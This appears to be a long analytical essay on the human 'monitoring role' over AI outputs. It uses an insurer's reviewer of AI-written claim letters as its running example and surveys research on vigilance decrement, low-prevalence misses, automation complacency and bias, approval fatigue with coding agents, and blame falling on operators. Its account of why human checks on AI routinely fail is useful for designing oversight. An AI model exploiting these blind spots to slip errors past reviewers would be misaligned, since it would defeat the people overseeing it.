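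Some writers defend human decision-making on grounds of dignity. They argue that a machine treats a person as an object when it decides something important about them, and that a human decision-maker shows respect. By that standard, an employee who phones a claimant, listens to the whole story and then confirms a mistaken refusal may have done well. A colleague who silently corrects the refusal, without ever treating the claimant as more than a file number, has done badly by the same standard, even though the claimant gets the money.

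Explaining a machine's decisions also differs from correcting its errors. Someone who explains decisions needs insight into them but no power to change them, as Crootof and colleagues point out, whereas someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. They also cite a 2021 study in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI contributed to them. A human explanation might therefore make a decision more acceptable whether or not the explanation is accurate. This should concern an insurer that relies on the same employee to explain decisions and catch errors, because skill at justifying decisions is not much help in noticing bad ones.

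A monitor may need to correct three kinds of error. The machine may have the facts wrong. It may be right in general but wrong for this case, for example if it estimates the risk of an operation assuming the patient will accept a blood transfusion, but the patient is a Jehovah's Witness. Or its results may fit its data but reflect a bias that society rejects. A reviewer who compares a letter with the claim file has a fair chance of finding a wrong fact, but might never learn about an unusual circumstance that isn't in the file. A bias may not show up in any single letter.

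Michigan's unemployment agency is the standard example of what happens without correction. It let a system called MIDAS accuse people of fraud and begin taking money from their wages and tax refunds with no human involved. An audit later found that 93% of these automated accusations were wrong. The error rate was much lower among accusations that a person had reviewed, but still very high, at 44%.

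One person often fills several roles, and those roles can conflict. Crootof and colleagues describe a person who must stay alert at the wheel of an automated truck, and who could be there to correct the software, to keep a job that a union has defended, or to take the blame after a crash. They observe that professionals who want to protect their jobs tend to argue that they catch errors, because this sounds better than saying they want to keep their jobs. The argument may be true, but someone should check it separately, since a trucker can keep the job for years without anyone finding out whether having a person at the wheel makes the truck safer.

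### Four features of the monitoring role

Many people correct errors as part of their work, including editors and teachers. The monitoring role is narrower. It is a job whose content is catching a machine's errors, and it has four features:

- The machine produces the output, and the person checks it.
- Letting the output pass is the expected response.
- Errors are a small minority of what the person sees.
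- The machine sets the pace.

This definition is an original synthesis, not an established term, and other writers use "monitoring" more broadly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when necessary. It counts any continuing comparison of a system's behavior with a benchmark as monitoring, which includes a developer tracking a model's average performance over several months. That developer monitors in the broader sense but doesn't have the monitoring role, because nobody expects the developer to pass or stop each output.

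The insurer's review job has all four features if the reviewer reads 240 finished letters a day, at two minutes each, and stops the ones with errors. At a 2% error rate, about five letters a day are wrong.

Because the AI writes the letters, the reviewer first sees each claim as a finished decision with reasons attached. An adjuster who had worked through the photographs and the policy would know which points were doubtful, but the reviewer has to infer them from a letter that may not mention them.

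Letting a letter pass is the expected response in the sense that it takes one click and needs no justification. Stopping a letter means writing down a reason, reopening the claim and perhaps arguing with a colleague. The imbalance is greater in this medical example. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who performs a thyroid ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, which an AI tool then flags as highly suspicious. To overrule the tool, the doctor has to document the decision, reassure the patient, justify skipping the biopsy and accept liability if the tool turns out to be right. This doctor isn't a monitor, having examined the patient personally, but the example shows how paperwork and liability can make it easier to agree with a machine even when the doctor has good grounds to disagree.

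The Michigan case does not count as monitoring because errors must be a small minority of the outputs. A reviewer who knew that nine out of ten accusations were false would open each file expecting to reject the accusation unless something supported it. That reviewer also corrects errors, but the job is quite different from that of someone who sees 235 good letters for every five bad ones. There is no exact cutoff, and a job in which a fifth of the outputs are wrong could reasonably be classified either way.

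The machine sets the reviewer's pace if the number of items to check depends on how fast it works rather than on how long a careful check takes. A gate helps somewhat because the letters wait for approval, but it helps little if the manager expects an empty queue every evening.

A monitoring role is also *fixed* if the person cannot choose what to examine, slow the flow or change tasks. These freedoms depend more on the employer's rules than on the AI. Suppose an insurer lets the person who reviews its AI's letters spend half an hour on a strange €30,000 fire claim, glance at the windshield repairs, hold back letters on a bad day, and swap tasks with a colleague after lunch. The AI sets the pace by default, so this is still a monitoring role, but it isn't fixed. If the software instead presents one letter after another, in order, for eight hours, and logs the reviewer as idle after three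 minutes, the role is fixed. The difference matters because a tired or overloaded reviewer would naturally use one of these freedoms, and without them can only vary how carefully they read.

### Six people at the insurer

Suppose the insurer employs six people who all work with the same AI. One is the monitor with the 240 letters.

An *author using a tool* writes to a family about a complicated fire claim and asks the AI to summarize a clause or improve a paragraph. The author already knows what the letter should say, so a wrong sentence tends to stand out. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow, in *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, describes wanting to quote something from a podcast when he couldn't remember which one. He ran 30 hours of audio through a transcription model, searched the text, and listened to the recording at that point to check the quotation.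 He was checking for the machine's errors, but only in the one sentence he had chosen to quote.

A *decision-maker taking advice* decides whether to pay a claim and treats the AI's estimate of the damage as one piece of evidence, much as a judge might treat a risk score. This person cannot just let the AI's output pass, because there is no decision until they make one. If the AI breaks down, they can do the same job more slowly, whereas a monitor would have nothing to do.

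An *exception handler* receives the 100 claims out of 1,000 that the AI is least sure about. Each is an open question, so the handler is not surprised by an unusual answer. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) gives the example of predictive maintenance, in which a system watches machinery continuously and the plant operator decides how to handle each warning. This is roughly the reverse of the monitoring role, but only if the warnings are useful. If 95 of the 100 claims are routine, the exception handler starts to expect routine claims and drifts back toward monitoring.

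An *auditor* takes 50 letters that went out last month and spends a week checking them against the full files. Of the five other people, the auditor is closest to the monitor, because both check AI-written letters that are mostly fine. But the auditor chooses the sample and sets the pace. Finding no errors is also a useful result for the auditor, who can report that the error rate looks low. A monitor who finds none all week can't tell whether there were no errors or they missed them.

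A *setter of limits* changes what the AI may do alone, for example by lowering the largest claim it may settle from €1,000 to €500. This differs from the work of the exception handler, who settles individual doubtful claims, because it changes which future claims will need a person. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* arranges interventions on a scale that helps to separate the two roles. At the low end, a user interrupts a process or takes it over by hand. Further up, a user changes the rules that will govern the process during some future period, for example so that deliveries of certain goods no longer count as a priority.

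| Person | Does the machine produce the output? | Is letting it pass the expected response? | Are errors rare in what the person sees? | Does the machine set the pace? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Author using a tool | Only parts of it | No | Varies | No |
| Decision-maker taking advice | No, only advice | No | Often | Usually not |
| Exception handler | No, it leaves the case open | No | No, if the filter works | Partly |
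| Auditor | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Setter of limits | Yes, but the person judges the rules | No | Does not apply | No |

### Testing the definition

When a programmer's coding agent shows an approval prompt before running a command, the prompt works as a gate because nothing happens until the programmer answers, but the programmer's task is mostly monitoring. The agent has written the command, "yes" is the expected answer, most commands are harmless, and the agent's progress determines when the next request appears. The fit with monitoring isn't perfect, because the programmer can slow the agent down by waiting to answer. But the programmer is also the agent's user and wants the work finished, and every careful check delays it.

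According to Mitchell and colleagues, answering such a prompt well requires the user to assess the step as an expert in the task would, anticipate unintended results, and keep track of the agent's plan, current state and past actions. They report that users instead approve one prompt after another and stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. Gaube and colleagues maintain that oversight never arises incidentally and that an organization has to assign people to it and train them. By that standard, the programmer answering these prompts is not an overseer.

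With some prompts, the programmer is briefly a decision-maker instead of a monitor. For example, if the agent asks which of two databases to use, there is no output to let pass, so the programmer has to choose.

Baum and Laux use the radiologist in breast screening as an example of a person who keeps an independent view. The AI flags likely abnormalities, and the radiologist looks at the image, considers the patient's history and decides on further tests. If the radiologist reads the image before seeing the flags, this is clearly decision-making with advice, and the AI could even be said to be checking the radiologist.

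The case is harder to classify when the AI's answer is on the screen from the start. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, an effect known as anchoring. The radiologist still has the image and must still reach a diagnosis, so the role is formally the same, but the diagnosis is less independent. If the AI writes the whole report and the radiologist reads and signs it, the job is monitoring. Gaube and colleagues treat a radiologist who reads scans with an AI tool as a user, whom a senior radiologist may audit, but they give a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report as an example of real-time oversight. This distinction makes sense if the role depends on who produced the report.

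Cancers are rare in screening whether or not a hospital uses AI, so radiologists have always searched for rare things. But the monitoring role requires the AI's mistakes to be rare, and those mistakes include false alarms about healthy tissue as well as missed cancers.

Programmers reviewed each other's code long before AI, to catch bugs, spread knowledge of the program, and teach junior colleagues. Code reviewers have a lot of freedom in how they correct errors. They can ask the author what a strange line is for, or send back a change that is too large to follow.

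When an agent writes the code, much of that can disappear. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which developers became "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and had trouble finding even simple problems. Experienced developers took shortcuts, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, or assuming code was correct if it passed its automated tests. Whether the reviewer has a monitoring role depends on how many changes they receive and how many they accept. A reviewer who sends back half of the agent's changes is closer to an editor, while one who gets thirty changes a day and accepts twenty-nine is a monitor, and probably a fixed one if the team's schedule assumes all thirty will be accepted.

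When a robotaxi stops at a blocked road and sends a request for help, a remote employee may look through its cameras and suggest a way around. This is exception handling, because the request alerts the employee to the problem. If the same employee must also watch video from ten moving cars and spot hazards that the software has missed, that part of the job is monitoring, even if the employer calls it something else.

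Gaube and colleagues call the two tasks *handover*, which means taking control when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence, and *error detection*, which means recognizing that the system is behaving wrongly and deciding whether to override it. The safety driver in the 2018 Uber crash was responsible for both. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes the driver's job as monitoring the car's systems and taking over in an emergency. This closely matched the fixed monitoring role, since the car did the driving, usually acceptably, and kept driving whether or not the driver was looking. Elish adds that Google's self-driving program had changed direction after deciding that it couldn't reasonably solve the problem of a car that drives itself except in the most difficult moments. A robotaxi that can stop safely and wait for an answer avoids part of that problem, but only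 when it recognizes that it needs help.

### How a job turns into monitoring

Any of these roles can change over time. For example, a claims adjuster might investigate eight claims a day before the insurer buys any AI. The insurer then buys an AI that estimates repair costs, which makes the adjuster a decision-maker with advice. Later, the AI also drafts the letters, and the adjuster rewrites about half of them. After the vendor releases a better model, the adjuster changes only one letter in fifty. The manager notices this and raises the quota to 240 a day. The adjuster has the same job title and must still approve the letters, but now has a monitoring role.

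This change could happen without anyone at the insurer deciding to make it. The better model was enough to make errors rare and approval the normal response, and raising the quota must have seemed sensible once errors fell. The insurer could see the change in its records of how many letters the adjuster gets in a day and how often the adjuster alters one, but not in the job description or a diagram of the approval process.

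Aviation went through a similar change over a longer period. Elish discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Two of its three pilots were fairly junior and had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where pilots spend more time monitoring the systems than controlling the plane. They were still called pilots, and when the autopilot cut out, they suddenly had to fly the plane themselves.

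Doctorow describes a summer reading list, printed in a newspaper supplement in 2025, that was full of books a chatbot had invented. The freelance writer credited with the list had produced nearly all of the 64-page supplement. A journalist who had once worked on similar lists recalled a team of three interns, supervised by an experienced editor and backed by a fact-checking department. Doctorow concludes that the writer's real job was to be the human in the loop for an AI that did the writing, on a schedule too tight to do that job well. He admits he does not know whether anyone had told the writer to use AI. The case fits the definition imperfectly because the errors were not rare. It better illustrates a lack of time, since looking up a few titles would have exposed the problem.

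### Does the role exist to absorb blame?

The writer apologized publicly, and Doctorow thinks this was the point of the job. He calls the writer an "accountability sink", Dan Davies's phrase for someone a company pays to take the blame for a machine's mistakes. He also calls the writer a "reverse centaur". In his usage, a centaur is a person assisted by a machine, as Doctorow is with his podcast transcripts, and a reverse centaur is a person who assists a machine. According to Kirkus Reviews, his 2026 book on the subject describes the reverse centaur as a human in the loop who has to confirm the AIs' judgments "at a superhuman clip", which is very nearly the monitoring role.

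Blodgett (2026), in *The Reverse Centaur*, quotes Doctorow's bluntest version of the argument, which is about radiologists. If the AI misses a tumor, the radiologist is at fault for signing the diagnosis, so the job "isn't really to oversee the AI's work" but to take the blame. Blodgett, who has worked in software for many years, recognizes this type of job. Miessler, in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, also likes the point but sees it as part of a longer process in which machines need people less and less, and finally not at all. On that view, people take the blame while machines need them only a little.

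Elish had made a more careful version of the argument. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over the technology, takes the blame for an accident and so protects the technology's reputation. Elish says that this can happen by accident or by intention, so the argument doesn't depend on an employer planning it.

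The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 is one of Elish's two main cases. The operators made it worse by shutting off pumps that supplied cooling water, because they thought there was too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so they had to infer it from a different tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that started the accident and had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

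Flight 447 is the other case. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the junior pilots pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. The plane stalled, and the angle between its wings and the oncoming air became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the stall warning came back. American headlines were mostly about the pilots, although Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them on other planes.

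Elish chose these two famous accidents because they illustrate the idea, so they can't show how common it is. In Elish's counterexample, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and people blamed the manufacturer and its software. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and the public heard about the accidents only after months of investigation. Elish suggests that crumple zones form more readily right after a dramatic accident, when an operator is visible and the causes are still unclear. The Uber crash fits this pattern. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had failed to recognize the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking had been switched off. Investigators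 also faulted the driver for braking too late, amid reports that she had been streaming video, so an operator with little control can still be partly at fault.

Crootof and colleagues add a naval case in which the imbalance is hard to defend. In 2017, the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship, killing ten sailors, after its crew lost track of which station was steering. The navigation system displayed this information in very small type. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed almost half a billion dollars to install a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

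All this is decent evidence that operators can get more blame than their control over events justifies, but much weaker evidence for Doctorow's claim about what the job is for. An insurer may hire a reviewer because a regulator expects one, or because its managers believe that reviewers catch mistakes. One way to find out is to ask whether the insurer would notice if the reviewer stopped catching any. If it never rechecks the letters the reviewer passed, it is paying for something other than detection, perhaps without having thought about it.

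Defenders of the role can reply that somebody has to be responsible, and that software can't be. In *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025) use the term "responsibility gap" for a mismatch between assigned responsibility and actual control that leaves nobody who can properly be held to account. Removing the reviewer's name from the letters would not close such a gap. Mao and colleagues argue that at least one person must keep both decisive control and an informed understanding of the results. Crootof and colleagues similarly argue that a person may legitimately be responsible if they have "the power, information, judgment, and time to make the final decision". Their example is a doctor whose software presents information but leaves the decision to the doctor.

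That reply seems right, and it gives us a way to check the charge about blame. The insurer's reviewer has the power to stop any letter and, with proper training, the judgment. It is doubtful that the reviewer has enough information if the screen shows only the AI's summary. Time is the worst problem. If a proper check of a claim takes fifteen minutes, a reviewer can do 32 in an eight-hour day, but this one approves 240 letters, or one every two minutes. It would be fair to hold the reviewer responsible for a mistake that a careful person would have seen in that time, such as a payment to the wrong name, but whoever decided that two minutes was enough is responsible for a misread policy clause on page 30.

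Toro-Tobon makes a similar complaint about hospitals. The US Food and Drug Administration, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them, which assumes that doctors who are already short of time can reliably catch the errors of complex software. Writing authority into a job description costs an employer nothing, but the employer has to pay for the time reviewers need. The insurer would need seven or eight reviewers instead of one to spend fifteen minutes on every letter, and its managers might then question whether the AI was worth buying.

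## Why people miss errors when they watch a reliable machine

Even with fifteen minutes for every letter, the insurer's reviewers would still be looking for rare mistakes in the work of a machine that is right 98% of the time. Psychologists have studied tasks like this since the Second World War, and their work points to five main reasons why people do them badly:

- Detection falls as time spent watching goes on (the vigilance decrement).
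- People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect).
- They check a machine less than its reliability warrants (automation complacency).
- They follow the machine's output in place of their own search for evidence (automation bias).
- They lose the skill to do the task themselves, along with their awareness of what is going on.

### Sensitivity and threshold

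Much of the argument about these effects relies on signal detection theory, which Tanner and Swets set out in 1954. Under this theory, the reviewer has some impression, weak or strong, that each letter is wrong. This impression is stronger on average for letters that are wrong, but some correct letters look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer stops a letter when the impression passes a certain threshold.

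A reviewer can therefore miss an error because wrong letters don't look different enough from correct ones, which is a matter of sensitivity, or because the reviewer demands too much evidence before stopping a letter, which is a matter of threshold. The usual measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags. The function z converts a share into the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. The reviewer in the background section's table caught 70% of wrong outputs and flagged 10% of correct ones, so d′ is 0.52 − (−1.28), or 1.8.

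If this reviewer becomes reluctant to flag letters and raises the threshold by half a standard deviation, the detection rate drops from 70% to 51%, the false-alarm rate drops from 10% to about 4%, and d′ stays at 1.8. If the detection rate had dropped to 51% while false alarms stayed at 10%, d′ would have fallen to 1.3. The reviewer misses the same number of errors in both cases, but only in the second has the reviewer become worse at telling good letters from bad ones.

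Jerison and Pickett raised a third possibility in 1963, that the person may not be looking. During such a lapse, the person stops both catching errors and raising false alarms.

### The vigilance decrement

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why its radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he built. A pointer like a clock hand moved around a blank white background in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. Observers watched it for two hours and reported the double jumps.

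*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, reports that the accuracy of participants in Mackworth's experiments fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. In later experiments, at least half of the eventual loss came within the first 15 minutes. Mackworth could reduce or prevent the decline with a half-hour break, feedback on performance or a telephone call. According to the review *The vigilance decrement* (2025), urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

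The familiar curve, steep at first and then flatter, describes groups. Hemmerich and colleagues point out that individuals rarely follow it closely. The insurer therefore couldn't use it to predict when a particular reviewer would start missing errors.

Researchers have argued for sixty years about what declines. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that observers only became more reluctant to report a signal, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that observers lost sensitivity, meaning they got worse at telling signals from background. Differences between the tasks explain part of the disagreement. Parasuraman (1979) found a loss of sensitivity only when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a remembered standard, such as the usual loudness of a tone. Detections and false alarms both fell in every version of the task, which suggests that observers became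 more reluctant to report a signal in all of them. See and colleagues (1995) later pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of them, with a fairly large average effect size of 0.73.

Thomson and colleagues (2016) replied that much of this loss might not be real. Many vigilance tasks are so easy that people raise almost no false alarms. If their threshold for responding then rises, detections drop but false alarms can barely fall, so calculated sensitivity declines even if actual sensitivity hasn't changed. To test this, the researchers asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. For one group, they mixed in words for animals without four legs, which led to more false alarms. Comparing responses to the targets and these lures showed that the threshold had risen but sensitivity had not changed.

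McCarley and Yamani (2021) used a different method and found lower sensitivity, a higher threshold and more lapses. When Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022) applied that method to a large existing data set, they found lapses but no good evidence of lost sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* argues that sensitivity sometimes declines, which seems right given how varied the tasks are. But the evidence is now stronger for higher thresholds and lapses than for lost sensitivity. By four o'clock, the insurer's reviewer may still be able to recognize a misread clause but decide it isn't worth reopening the claim, or may approve the letter while thinking about something else.

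### Boredom or depleted effort

The decline has two main explanations, which differ on whether watching is too easy or too hard. In underload theories, monotony bores people until they do the task mindlessly or think about something else. In overload theories, sustained watching is hard work that uses up limited mental resources faster than people can restore them.

One way to test these explanations is to make the task more demanding, which should steepen the decline if people are running out of resources and help if they are bored. Experiments support both predictions. Hemmerich and colleagues cite some in which higher demands made the decline worse, particularly after lost sleep, and others in which people did worse on an undemanding task than on two tasks at once. People also report that their minds wander more as a session continues, which fits boredom. But *Mapping between cognitive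 theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that early boredom theories could not explain why people find these tasks effortful, tiring and stressful.

One compromise is that an intermediate load is best. In an experiment, Luna and colleagues found a marked decline under low and high loads but none under an intermediate load, though later studies have not always replicated this result. Another compromise, the opportunity-cost account, holds that people's mental resources stay the same throughout, but that they keep weighing the dull task, mostly without noticing, against whatever else they could be doing or thinking about.

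Another weakness of the depletion theory is that its supporters have often been vague about what runs out. One proposal is the glucose available to active brain cells, with a reserve that the brain can draw on if the task seems worth it. Hemmerich and colleagues think this needs more evidence. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single explanation will cover everything. Boredom and effort are compatible anyway, since forcing yourself to stay awake in a dull lecture can be both boring and exhausting.

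### Does the decline happen outside the laboratory?

Hancock's more radical objection is that the vigilance decrement is mostly a product of the experiments, because experimenters make people watch something they have no reason to care about. Hemmerich and colleagues answer that researchers have found similar declines in automated driving and military surveillance, but accept that the experiments should be more realistic.

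*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), the largest study of real work, gives Hancock considerable support. It analyzed how 360 experts in England read the mammograms of more than a million women. The share of cancers they caught did not fall over as many as 200 cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most of them over two hours. They also got faster, from 74 seconds per woman at the start to 55 seconds at the 200th. The share of women they called back for more tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms.

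Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that the experts raised their thresholds, as observers do in the laboratory, but missed few additional cancers as a result because they had begun by calling back women with only minimal signs. Someone who starts with a stricter threshold might miss more. A Norwegian study of 148 radiologists did find that cancer detection fell slightly over the first 100 cases, by about 5% in relative terms.

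The English experts also chose their own pace and breaks, so their work wasn't fixed in the sense used in the previous section. The study did not compare them with experts who lacked these freedoms, so it can't show that the freedoms protected them. But it does weaken the claim that anyone who looks for rare things for more than half an hour will start missing them. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier studies that had tested for the decrement in real work, out of hundreds of publications on the subject.

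### The low-prevalence effect

Even a reviewer who never tired would still tend to miss wrong letters, because they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to search for targets in pictures somewhat like X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

The leading explanation is that two thresholds change. As people correctly answer "nothing here" again and again, they give up each search sooner and demand more evidence before calling something a target. Demanding more evidence can be reasonable when errors are rare. At the insurer, there are 49 correct letters for every wrong one. Suppose a letter has an odd feature that is 20 times as common in wrong letters as in correct ones. The odds that the letter is wrong are then 20 to 49, a probability of about 29%, so it is still probably fine. A reviewer who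 considers a false alarm as bad as a missed error should let it pass. But a missed error may be far worse than a needless check, and if so, the reviewer should stop the letter even at 29%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity had a very large effect on the threshold for reporting a target (an effect size of 1.80) and no reliable effect on sensitivity. Experts and novices did not reliably differ. The true effect on the threshold is probably somewhat smaller, since small studies reported more extreme results, which can be a sign that researchers left weaker results unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also couldn't get usable data for more than half of the comparisons that met their criteria. Most of the conditions they included had targets in 2% to 5% of trials, which is close to the insurer's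 error rate.

Evidence also comes from working professionals. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes how Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workflow of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Readers missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half of the women had cancer, they missed 12%. The comparison is persuasive because the images were identical, but the radiologists may also have behaved differently in the test session because they had no real patients.

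People miss extremely rare targets even more often. In a mobile game about airport screening, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Reviewers at an insurer with an overall error rate of 2% might therefore be good at catching wrong amounts, which turn up every day, but poor at catching a kind of error they see once a year.

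*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) suggests that people often notice the rare targets they seem to miss, but only after pressing the wrong key. Twenty young adults searched pictures of everyday objects for a tool such as a hammer, and half of them could press a key to correct their previous answer. Those without the key missed 10% of tools when half of the pictures had one and 31% when only 2% did. Those with it missed 4% and 10%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Almost all the corrections were of missed tools.

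The experiment shows that some misses are slips of the hand, as when a programmer taps "yes" and immediately thinks "wait, no." This finding applies best to fast decisions. Participants answered in under three seconds on average, whereas Fleck and Mitroff give 30 to 90 seconds as typical for reading an X-ray. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people still missed many rare targets in more difficult, luggage-like pictures even when they could correct themselves, so the correction key doesn't remove the problem in general. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, reports no increase in misses for rarer targets, even among novices, possibly because the task was easy.

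Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in the threshold when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, since this feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. In some experiments where people sort items into categories without feedback, the threshold moves the other way, and people start to count milder cases as targets. This could happen to an insurer's reviewer, who rarely learns which passed letters were wrong and whose job is partly to sort letters into acceptable and unacceptable. After weeks without a serious error, the reviewer might start stopping letters over clumsy wording, which would look diligent but wouldn't necessarily catch more letters that misread a policy.

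### Complacency and the dispute over the word

Unlike the experiments described so far, the one by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave people a machine to rely on. Volunteers in a simple flight simulation had to keep an aircraft on target and manage its fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. Sometimes the system missed a fault, and the volunteer was supposed to notice and deal with it. The system's reliability stayed constant at a high or low level for some volunteers and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

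After about 20 minutes, the volunteers whose automation had constant reliability were catching about a third of the faults it missed, while those whose automation had variable reliability were catching about four fifths. Average reliability can't easily explain this difference, because the variable system spent half its time at each of the two constant levels. Steady behavior seems to have led people to stop checking. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, however, volunteers caught nearly all the faults, so complacency in this experiment depended on having something else to do.

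The main criticism of complacency as an explanation is that people with three tasks have to neglect something, and neglecting the task that a machine already handles is sensible. Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued that a missed fault does not prove complacency, because even someone who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault occurs. To call a person complacent, researchers would have to work out how often the person should have checked and show that the person checked less often. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) went further and said that words like "complacency" only rename what happened without explaining it. Saying that an operator missed a fault because of complacency may mean little more than that the operator wasn't looking.

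Suppose a full check of a letter catches every error and costs the insurer €10 in wages. If 2% of letters about windshield claims are wrong and each error costs €300 on average, a check saves an average of €6, which is less than it costs. If 5% of letters about large fires are wrong and each error costs €8,000, a check saves an average of €400. A reviewer who skims both kinds of letter is therefore complacent, but one who skims only the windshield letters and reads the fire letters closely is dividing attention well, even though some windshield errors will be missed.

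Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) accepted much of this criticism. They treated complacency as a way people divide their attention when they have several tasks, and they wanted researchers to measure what people look at rather than infer complacency from bad results. The term seems worth keeping in the narrower sense defined above, which is checking less than the machine's reliability warrants. However, the critics' standard is hard to apply because nobody can work out how much checking is right without knowing the machine's error rate.

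### Automation bias

Complacent people don't check enough. People with automation bias also use the machine's output in place of evidence, sometimes even when contrary evidence is in front of them.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students perform a simulated flight task in which they watched several gauges. Half of the students also had an automated aid that told them when something needed a response. The aid was usually right, the gauges were always right, and the students knew this.

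The aid sometimes failed to prompt a response when one was needed. Students with the aid responded correctly to only 59% of these events, compared with 97% for students who watched the gauges without it. Skitka and colleagues called the students' missed responses errors of omission. The aid also sometimes gave instructions that the gauges showed to be wrong. Students followed about 65% of these, making errors of commission.

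Both errors could easily occur at the insurer. The reviewer makes an error of omission if the AI's letter doesn't mention that a policy had expired and the reviewer doesn't think to check the date. It is an error of commission if the AI writes that the policy excludes storm damage and the reviewer approves the refusal, even though the policy page open on the screen shows that storm damage is covered. The second error is more disturbing because a better display of the evidence might not prevent it.

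Experienced people also miss errors. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, mentions flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time even though they had the information to catch the problem. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) pooled several studies of automated advice, mostly in medical decisions, and calculated that wrong advice increased the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. That is a much smaller effect than Skitka and colleagues found in students, and the students' figures are probably a poor guide to how often professionals follow bad advice.

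AI that writes prose may add to the problem. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took a chatbot's fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign that its answer was accurate. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, suggests that a language model's caveats and explanations make it seem as if a second supervisor were already checking the work, so the human supervisor relaxes. He has no experiment to support this, but it is plausible because a language model, unlike a faulty gauge, can give reasons for a wrong answer.

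### Losing skill and losing track

The four effects described so far can appear within an hour. Bainbridge (1983) was more concerned with what happens to operators over months and years. Her paper argued from experience of industrial plants and reported no experiment. She pointed out that people lose skills they don't use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner by the time the machine fails. The failure is also likely to be unusual, so the operator needs more skill than before.

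She separated this from a second loss, that of the feel people have for what a process is doing and where it is heading when they run it by hand. Researchers now call this *situation awareness*. Bainbridge noted that operators at some plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel, but someone who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested the second loss by giving people a series of driving decisions with different amounts of computer help, then taking the help away. Those who had relied on full automation took longer to decide by themselves. They had noticed the relevant facts about as well as the others but understood less of what the facts meant. The insurer's reviewer could likewise read every line of a summary and still not see that the repair estimate makes no sense for that kind of car.

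Researchers have recently looked for skill loss in people who use AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the tool, doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% in the few months afterwards. But the researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in the patients or the workload could account for some of the drop.

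Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomized experiment with 52 programmers, most of them fairly junior, who had to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant scored about 50% on a quiz afterwards, and those who worked by hand scored about 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding bugs, the skill a person needs to check an AI's code. Unlike the Polish study of experts who may lose a skill, this result is about people who never acquire one. The experiment measured learning over a single short task, so it doesn't show whether the programmers would have caught up later.

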